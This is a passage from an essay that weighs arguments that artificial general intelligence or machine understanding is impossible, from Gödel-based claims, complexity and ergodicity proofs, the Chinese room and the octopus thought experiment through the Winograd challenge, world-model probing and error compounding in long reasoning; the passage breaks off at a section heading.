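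The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result against mechanism in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). He argued that a machine that produces mathematical truths by following rules is a formal system, so there is a sentence G that it cannot prove but that a human mathematician can see is true. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the same holds for any other machine. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994, and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can reproduce. The argument still has supporters. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) puts it first in a list of challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

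To assert G, Lucas's mathematician has to know that S is consistent. Gödel established that if S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional statement as well as any mathematician can. She may have good reason to believe that a simple system is consistent, but Lucas needs her to know it about a system that supposedly captures all of her own mathematical reasoning. Nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent, and there is some evidence that it isn't. Gottlob Frege tried to found arithmetic on axioms that seemed to him to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

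Turing had already made the main reply in his 1950 paper. He accepted that any particular machine has limits of this kind, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of them. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas's reasoning supported only a much weaker conclusion, roughly that if a person is a machine, she cannot work out which machine she is. That limit wouldn't stop an engineer from building such a machine.

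Gödel's theorem also has little bearing on the machines that people now argue about. An LLM that writes proofs sometimes contradicts itself, so its assertions do not form a consistent formal system and the theorem does not limit them. No ordinary intellectual job requires people to establish the Gödel sentence of their own mind, either. Even if Penrose were entirely right, some kind of artificial intelligence could still be possible. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that human thought may be a computation in some sense, though one beyond a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of what a digital computer can do. If the brain does use exotic physics, engineers might one day build a device that uses it too.

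### The Ingenia theorem

Lucas and Penrose denied that the mind is a computer, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that it may be one. If it is, then a program that behaves as people do must exist, because human brains are running it. They claim to prove that learning from data cannot find such a program in any realistic amount of time, and conclude that confident talk of imminent AGI is false.

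One proof involves an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is described by a string of n binary digits, and a subset B(s) of all possible behaviours B counts as human-like in that situation.

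Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to produce a program A that fits within a given size limit K and satisfies this condition for situations drawn from D:

Probability that A(s) is in B(s) ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the score of a random guesser, so ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do a little better than that. Her method only has to succeed with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

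According to the theorem, this task is intractable. Roughly, a problem is tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a computer can do easily, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is impractical. Like most results in this field, the theorem depends on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Most computer scientists believe these conjectures, but nobody has proved them.

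The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would yield a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of paired data (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit, together with a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly.
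- No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y appreciably better than a coin toss.

The solver has to tell perfection from chance. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof which implies that this problem is intractable, even though it sounds easy.

If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, she could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and setting K equal to k. She could then test the program it returned on fresh samples. If a perfect predictor exists, each run will find a program that beats chance with probability at least δ(n), so she runs the method many times and keeps the best result. For example, if one run in 10,000 succeeds, the probability that 50,000 runs all fail is less than 1 per cent. If no program of that size beats chance, no run will produce one. She therefore answers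 "perfect" if her best program does well on the fresh samples and "chance" if it doesn't, and she is almost always right. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so her method cannot exist.

van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from this. They describe any AI system that engineers produce in the next few decades as at best a "decoy", which will be wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. If a system seems human-like, in their view, its testers have not been strict enough. They also extend the result to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, on the grounds that each of these is already open-ended. And they deny that engineers could build a mind piece by piece, because a practical way to make all the pieces and join them would be a practical way to make the whole.

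Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Van Rooij and her colleagues define D as the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the task, but their proof lets D be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. A learning method might work very well on human behaviour but fail on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance. Dr Ingenia could not use such a method to solve that problem, so the contradiction does not arise. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every efficiently sampled distribution that a small program could predict. Computer scientists have known results of that kind since the 1980s.

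The error is easier to see with logic puzzles. In a problem called SAT, a solver is given a list of logical conditions and must decide whether they can all be true at once. SAT is hard in general, but many individual puzzles are easy. There is a fast method, for example, when every condition involves only two variables. Someone who says that a particular puzzle is hard because SAT is hard has not examined that puzzle, and Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij and her colleagues made the same mistake with human behaviour.

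Guerzhoy also shows that their proof would rule out tasks that machines can learn. Nothing in it depends on the data coming from people, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The same reasoning would then show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines have been doing since 2012. His second example is the task of judging whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The proof would rule this out too, although it is easy to learn for images of any size. This example answers the possible objection that the theorem describes what happens as n grows, while ImageNet has a fixed size.

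#### Why structure in the data matters

Human behaviour is structured. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language, and the scenes that people react to contain objects with edges and surfaces. Whether a machine can learn from such data depends on how well its built-in preferences suit that structure. These preferences are called inductive bias in machine learning, and the "no free lunch" theorems show why every learner needs some.

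Suppose an image has three pixels, each black or white, and a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no label for seven of the eight possible images. Exactly two labelling rules fit those labels, and they disagree about the eighth image. A learner that treats every conceivable rule as equally likely can only guess, and averaged over all rules, no learner does better than any other. A learner does better in practice if it favours certain rules in advance and those rules tend to hold in the world. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for instance, apply the same small filters at every position in the image, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right.

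Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and her colleagues would have to prove that no inductive bias could produce AGI, and that this would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. He does not claim to know of an inductive bias that would work, and he allows that nobody may ever find one. After a talk by van Rooij, Neerlandistiek (2024) summarised the theorem as holding without additional assumptions about the class of models. But the theorem also makes almost no assumptions about the data, so it is not specific to human behaviour.

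One possible repair to the proof starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including some, such as those used in cryptography, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If human behaviour includes enough of this, some of it may be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do such calculations on paper. The learner's task is much easier if the data include this written working, and without it the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither people nor machines can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

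van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has laid weight on the restriction to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. But a computer can also efficiently produce scrambled codes and ungrammatical nonsense, so the restriction leaves in a great deal that no human does. Guerzhoy lists his critique as a 2026 publication in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that printed the original theorem.

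Existing systems are also evidence against van Rooij and her colleagues' reading of the theorem. They say that AI systems fail to match human behaviour even slightly better than chance. Yet an LLM can predict the next fragment of text a person has written, from tens of thousands of possible fragments, far better than random guessing, even in writing it has never seen. That doesn't make it a mind, and it may still make mistakes that no person would, but predicting what people write is a piece of human behaviour that it has learned from data.

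Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution in his taxonomy. If people are physical organisms, a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. Anyone who thinks no such process could feasibly do this must believe either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. The argument counts against the broader claim in the abstract of van Rooij and colleagues, that creating systems with human-like cognition is intrinsically intractable. It does not affect the formal theorem, because evolution selected for survival and did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

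Children are a closer comparison, because they learn from samples of what other people say and do, and they learn within a few years. They start with brains that suit the task, but Dr Ingenia was free to use any method, so she could have built a learner that starts with the same advantages.

### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the more sweeping claim, first made in their 2022 book, that AGI is mathematically impossible by any method, including learning. University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* compares the idea of AGI to a perpetual motion machine and quotes Smith as saying that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

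Landgrebe and Smith's argument has three premises. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living organism in its natural and social surroundings. Mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes. A computer can only run mathematical models. If all three are true, no computer can reproduce what the system does. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* finds their book reminiscent of Dreyfus and Penrose, but Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists who think the mind is entirely physical but beyond our power to model.

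The 2026 paper bases the second premise on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a fair die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each. Formally, the state of the system moves according to a fixed rule, and the system is ergodic if every set of states that the rule maps exactly onto itself has probability 0 or 1. This means it has no separate regions where a case could stay trapped for ever. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the average over time equals the average over all states, for almost every starting point.

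Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the alternative with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so wealth appears to grow by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once, in either order, has multiplied her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a loss of about 5 per cent a round, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

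Both figures are correct. If everyone starts with $100, then after two rounds a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, though three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money, so the average is a poor guide to how any one player will do.

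Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training minimises a model's average error on past examples, and standard theory guarantees that the model will do about as well on new examples only if they come from the same distribution. A program trained on a restaurant's bookings up to the end of 2019 would have failed in April 2020, however accurate it had been before, because the pandemic had closed the dining rooms. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, the future will always differ from the training data in this way, and nobody can sample human intelligence adequately.

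The gamble supports this less than it might seem to. It is non-ergodic, but it is also completely understood, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out what will happen to the typical player. Peters deals with the problem by studying the growth rate of wealth, which does behave ergodically. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. In that case, it illustrates what "non-ergodic" means but gives no evidence that non-ergodic processes are beyond mathematics.

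A process can also be non-ergodic without any change in the distribution. A bag might contain equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. If someone draws one coin and tosses it forever, the result will be all heads or all tails, while the average over the whole bag is half and half, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet the bag never changes, and a program that has observed tosses of a few coins from it can predict every toss of a new coin after the first. The restaurant's program failed because the world had changed, and whether the world changes too much for a learner depends on the particular world and learner.

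Landgrebe and Smith also treat the lack of a guarantee as proof that failure is certain. They are right that low error in training does not guarantee low error after conditions change, but many methods work without a guarantee, including backpropagation. To prove impossibility, they would have to show that every possible program fails once conditions change, and learning theory contains no such result.

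#### Universal approximation

Supporters of neural networks often answer such arguments with the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. According to these theorems, a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

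Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. First, the theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. Second, the theorems cover only bounded regions, while in life new inputs keep falling outside the previous range. Third, the theorems assume a fixed function, but the right response to a situation keeps changing.

The first reply is correct, and it repeats the lesson of *Perceptrons* that networks can represent far more than anyone knows how to teach them. The third is weaker, because a fixed function can take the past as one of its inputs. The program that watches the coins always predicts whatever came up last time, so its predictions change with the coin even though its rule stays the same. Similarly, an LLM with fixed weights will give different answers when a user tells it that the situation is different. This shows only that a fixed function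 can adapt to some changes. Finding out how large a change a given system can handle requires testing it.

#### Simulating a brain

The other standard answer comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer (a quantum computer, in his version) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a finite physical system, so in principle a computer can simulate it, and the simulation would presumably be as intelligent as the brain.

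Landgrebe and Smith reply first that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, which is true, and second that a simulation needs the equations and the starting state. For a brain, this means the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. Nobody has those equations or could take the measurements, which is a good reason to expect that engineers won't build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. But the obstacle is practical, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulation in principle is compatible with their position. Perpetual motion contradicts a law of physics, so the claim that the necessary models can't be obtained in practice is much weaker than the comparison with perpetual motion suggests.

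The obstacle also matters only if an intelligent machine has to reproduce the whole system that makes people intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without reproducing any of it. General intelligence may differ from chess in this respect, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Their third reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, and would not provide a model that predicts that world. That standard is too high, because a real brain also follows only one path and cannot predict the world. If the simulated brain coped as well as the real one, it would be generally intelligent by any ordinary standard.

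#### Would the argument rule out people?

People face the same changing world that machines supposedly cannot handle, and they adapt to it, even though each person's experience is limited to a single life and offers no guarantee about next year. If learning from a limited past could not prepare any system for new conditions, people could not adapt either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence.

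They can consistently avoid the contradiction by saying that the brain works without a mathematical model, whereas a computer needs one. But then non-ergodicity is not what rules out machine intelligence, since a physical system can evidently deal with a non-ergodic world without a complete model of it. They now need to show that no algorithm can capture whatever the brain does instead. Saying that the brain is a complex system, and that nobody can model complex systems adequately, only repeats the second premise. The phrase "without any preparation" also does not fit the brain, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and takes two decades to mature.

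Landgrebe and Smith spend several pages on flaws in existing benchmarks, though they concede that bad tests cannot prove their thesis. They also make a prediction that could count against it. If testers keep renewing their problems and hold them back from training, they say, machines will fail, because they cannot cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long message a user types is a new sequence, and LLMs routinely answer such messages. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail when the kind of problem is new as well as the wording. But Landgrebe and Smith report that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests that resist contamination, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they cannot cope at all.

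## Can a system trained only on text understand anything?

Critics of language models also point to what the training data leave out. A model trained only on text has never seen a dog or been bitten by one, so they argue that it can't know what "dog" means. Some add that it will therefore make mistakes that no competent speaker would make. Others think it would not understand even if it made no mistakes.

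### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle, gives the classic argument that flawless performance is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching some symbols with others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to work out, from the shapes alone, which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what anyone has asked. Searle argued that a computer also only manipulates symbols by their shape, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

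Searle objected to strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He accepted what he called weak AI, the use of computers to simulate thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a broader target, functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects, whether they occur in neurons or transistors.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as nobody expects a single neuron to understand English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The encyclopedia quotes him as saying that "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him" then, and Searle argued that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese.

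This answer assumes that if anything in the man's head understood Chinese, he would know about it. It also relies on us picturing a man with a manageable rulebook. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion sums to produce one fragment of a word. A man who did one sum a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce that fragment. It's hard to have reliable intuitions about what such a process could understand.

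The robot reply puts the computer in a body with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle said the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The brain simulator reply has the program copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and Searle imagined the man doing this with water pipes and valves, still without understanding Chinese. He also rejected a combination of all three replies. When critics pointed out that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour too, he said he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. Other critics expected future machines to have whatever brains have. Searle granted that they might, since he had argued only that a program is not enough.

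The robot reply matters most for language models. Someone who accepts it can agree that the man in the room understands nothing, attribute this to his isolation from the things the symbols stand for, and expect a robot to understand more.

### An octopus on the cable

Searle assumed from the start that his machine gave perfect answers. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) asked whether a system trained only on text could give such answers. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey, called communicative intent. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, involves an actual window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A language model's training data contain countless expressions but no intents,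 so Bender and Koller argue that the model has no way to learn the relation between them.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A talked about ropes and nails. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

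Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They gave A's plea for help against a bear to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. One continuation recommended punching the bear and running to the store. Another said to place the sticks over your head, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear". They then asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They judged this arithmetic problem to be "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

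That prediction had already failed when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model that also learned only by predicting text. Given a few examples in the prompt, it solved every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test. Current models also give sensible advice about bears.

Bender and Koller had considered whether more text would help, and decided it wouldn't. People constantly have new things to say, they wrote, so their octopus, O, "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But a system that has picked up the rule for addition doesn't need to memorise every sum. Comparing an LLM's training to the octopus's is also misleading, because O has only overheard two people chatting, while an LLM's training text includes survival manuals, physics textbooks and many accounts of encounters with bears.

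Guerzhoy, whose reply to the Ingenia theorem relied on the structure of real data, similarly objects that the definition of form can't settle whether a learner can predict physical processes by induction. The answer depends on what our universe is like, and he thinks the history of physics is evidence about that.

Another of Bender and Koller's examples shows how hard it is to separate form from meaning. They imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do, and then asking it to run one. Their point was that this would plainly be unfair to the model. Later models can often predict what a short program will print. Bender and Koller had noted that GitHub also contains unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input, and they counted these as partial grounding. They thought a developer would have to equip a learner specially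 to use them, but LLMs were not equipped this way. Ordinary writing also contains passages that work like unit tests, such as a worked sum or a recipe's note on what happens if you leave out the yeast.

The argument applies only to systems trained on text alone. Bender and Koller say that photographs, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, could teach a model some meaning. Today's leading models train on images, people's ratings and the results of running code as well as on text, so their success doesn't refute the claim. GPT-3 is better evidence because it was trained only on text, and it passed the arithmetic part of the test.

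### "Stochastic parrots"

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which gave critics of LLMs their best-known phrase. Most of the paper is about harm. It discusses the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text collected from the web, the difficulty of documenting so much data, and the research that large models displace. None of this implies that the models are incapable, and fluent models may do more harm than clumsy ones. (Bender later took up the industry's effects at length with the sociologist Alex Hanna in *The AI Con*.)

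The phrase comes from a claim about what language models can do. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning, and says that readers supply the coherence they find. It also attributes high scores on tests of understanding to superficial cues. There was good evidence for that in 2021. Bender and Koller report that BERT, a Google model, did remarkably well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when other researchers added negated copies of the questions so that telltale words no longer gave away the answers.

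The claim that a language model works "without reference to meaning" follows from Bender and Koller's definition, so test scores can't confirm or refute it. But if a model is only "haphazardly stitching together" text, it should fail on problems unlike anything in its training text, and researchers who look inside it should find no orderly representation of the situation the text describes.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

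Before the era of LLMs, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to catch this kind of superficial success. It uses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large". The test-taker must work out what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. He named the test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first such pair. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers its history.

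The pairs seemed to rule out shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the nearest noun will be right half the time, while people score about 95 per cent. The designers also banned pairs that word associations could solve. This rule excludes, for example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. To beat chance, a program seemed to need knowledge of trophies, suitcases and what fits inside what.

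In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it.

The only competition, held in 2016, used 60 pronoun problems from published writing. The organisers meant them to be about as hard as Levesque's, but they did not come in matched pairs. The best of six programs scored 58 per cent, and most of the others relied on knowledge their programmers had added for the published examples, which did not help with new ones. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5 per cent on the main set of 273 sentences by further training a pretrained language model on similar puzzles. By November another team had reached 90.1 per cent.

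Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that the challenge was easy to mark and natural for people, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine must do so too. Dreyfus had made the same mistake about chess. The puzzles were also meant to be unsolvable by word association, but 37 of the 273 could be solved that way. A model specially trained on pronouns might use the fact that large things don't fit in small ones only when working out what a pronoun refers to.

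Kocijan and colleagues were right not to credit the systems of 2019 with common sense, since models that chose the correct answer often could not pick the correct explanation for it. Their worry about special training doesn't apply to GPT-3, which scored about 88 per cent without any, though the puzzles had been on the web for years and OpenAI found many of them in its training data. They also suggested harder tests, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions, both of which LLMs now do every day. By the designers' own standard, the evidence for some kind of common sense is much stronger than when they wrote.

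### LeCun's table

Kocijan and colleagues thought AI was more likely to go wrong about a pot being knocked off a counter than about whether machines could be conscious. Yann LeCun made a similar but bolder prediction in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will obviously move too. But LeCun believed that no text anywhere explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

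Unlike Searle, LeCun does not object to statistics. He told Fridman it was "quite possible that intelligence is just statistics", and that training a machine to fill in missing parts of its data was the best approach anyone had proposed. But he thought text was the wrong data. He said that babies learn how objects behave mostly by watching, and that a cat learns this with about 800 million neurons, yet no machine had as much common sense as a house cat. Later in 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the point more generally in *AI and the limits of language*. The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* quotes their conclusion that systems trained only on text are "doomed to a shallow understanding".

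OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Users tried LeCun's question on it and its successors, and got the right answer, that the object moves with the table. These trials were informal and the question had become famous, so they are weak evidence on their own. *PIQA* (2019), a broader test, tests whether people or models can pick which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle (by squeezing the bottle first, then releasing it over the yolk). People scored 95 per cent, the best model of 2019 about 77 per cent, and GPT-3 about 83 per cent in 2020 without special training, though OpenAI flagged possible contamination there too.

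LeCun may well be right that nobody writes down what happens to an object on a pushed table, but he was wrong to infer that text contains no information about it. Forbes and Choi (2017) had already explained in *Verb Physics* why that doesn't follow. People rarely state obvious facts, such as that a house is bigger than the person who lives in it, but those facts affect how they talk. "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. Similarly, stories in which someone bumps a table and spills the coffee carry information about tables and what stands on them.

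LeCun has also argued from the quantity of data. In *AI for the Real World* (Gamble), he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a modern LLM, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. This is a good reason to train machines on video, but it gives little support to the idea that human-level intelligence needs visual data, because people who are blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else.

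His broader position doesn't depend on the table example, because a model that can answer questions about tables may still be unable to guide a robot around one. He wants machines to have a world model so that they can compare plans before they move. His example is a learner driver who knows, without trying it, that steering towards a cliff would be a bad idea.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for a picture of the situation in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They usually train a probe, a small program, to read some fact from those numbers. The best-known case is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists did not describe the board, yet *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that a probe can recover the contents of every square with over 99 per cent accuracy. A probe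 might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the activations to change a piece on this internal board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

LLMs trained on ordinary text contain similar structures. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that Meta's Llama-2 encodes where places are and when events happened, in a form that a simple probe can read. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs also encode the positions of objects in a described scene. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs stitch text together haphazardly.

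But the pictures can be badly wrong even when the predictions are good. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always gave a valid route, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. When they closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. In 2025 Vafa and others trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, but the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity. These results show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct model of the world. But both networks learned from narrow data and neither was an LLM, so the results don't show how often LLMs have this problem.

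*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites failures in LLMs too, including losing track of a changing situation and making mistakes in multi-step causal reasoning. A model may also represent something and then not use it. If a prompt arranges familiar words in an unfamiliar pattern, such as a grid in which "apple" is next to "bird", an LLM's activations can come to reflect the new pattern, but *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models have trouble applying it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples in the prompt can get them to do so, which suggests that at least part of the difficulty is in getting models to use what they have already represented.

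Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes strict criteria, including a check that the representation isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. But its definition covers only the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work, so a network could meet it and still lack what LeCun is asking for.

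### Meaning after every test

*Can Machines Think Redux*, a newsletter essay by Twilight Patriot, illustrates how a testable claim can turn into an untestable one. He had asked several models to list the Super Bowls in which the winning score was a prime number, and they all failed. He explained that people rarely discuss football scores and prime numbers together, so a pattern-matcher could not think about both at once. Eleven months later, newer models usually succeeded by writing a short program. He did not count this as thinking, because a person with the list of scores wouldn't need a program. But writing that program requires bringing scores and primes together, which he had said the models could not do. He fairly offers new tests, but his verdict that machines don't really reason did not depend on the result of the old one.

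A better argument against machine understanding doesn't require machines to fail at anything. A perfectly forged banknote would pass every check at the till but still not be genuine, because whether a note is genuine depends on where it came from. Meaning could depend on origin in the same way. If the octopus, by matching patterns, had sent A excellent instructions for fighting off the bear, she would have survived. But the octopus would not have been warning or helping her, because it didn't know that she was in danger or that there was anyone to help. This matters whenever we care about more than the information in a message. An apology, for example, has value because somebody is sorry, so the same words from a system that isn't sorry are not an apology.

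One objection is that people also learn a lot from words alone. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, and people blind from birth use colour words correctly. People today can talk about Napoleon because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him, and an LLM's training text is part of the same chain. Defenders of the claim can answer that people learn their first words among real things and other people, then use those words to understand the rest, while the model has nothing to start from. Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison with trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

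That is a serious answer, but it applies only to systems trained on text. Defenders have to decide whether a model gains what was missing when it also learns from images and from the results of its own actions. Bender and Koller allow that it might gain some of it, while Searle would say that such training only gives the model more symbols.

Whichever of them is right, a lack of meaning in this sense is no reason to expect a machine to fail at a particular task. Bender and Koller thought it was, so they predicted that no pure language model would be able to add three and five.

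## Do small errors doom long chains of reasoning?

A model that can add three and five may still slip somewhere in a calculation with a thousand steps. Yann LeCun argues that slips of this kind rule out human-level intelligence for LLMs. An LLM writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and each new token depends on the tokens before it. Researchers call such a model autoregressive. LeCun supposes that each token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If so, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

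(1 − e)ⁿ

and this shrinks exponentially as n grows. Better training makes e smaller, but LeCun says that it can never remove the problem, and that the cure is a model that isn't autoregressive. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether the systems people actually run behave like this.

The Towers of Hanoi is a convenient test because everyone agrees what counts as a step. The player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right will finish without a mistake about 36 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36). Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves, and to have an even chance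 of finishing without a mistake, the model could average only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, that chance falls from 36 per cent with ten disks to 13 per cent with eleven and under 2 per cent with twelve, so performance can seem to collapse suddenly even when the error rate per move stays the same.

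### Independence and correction

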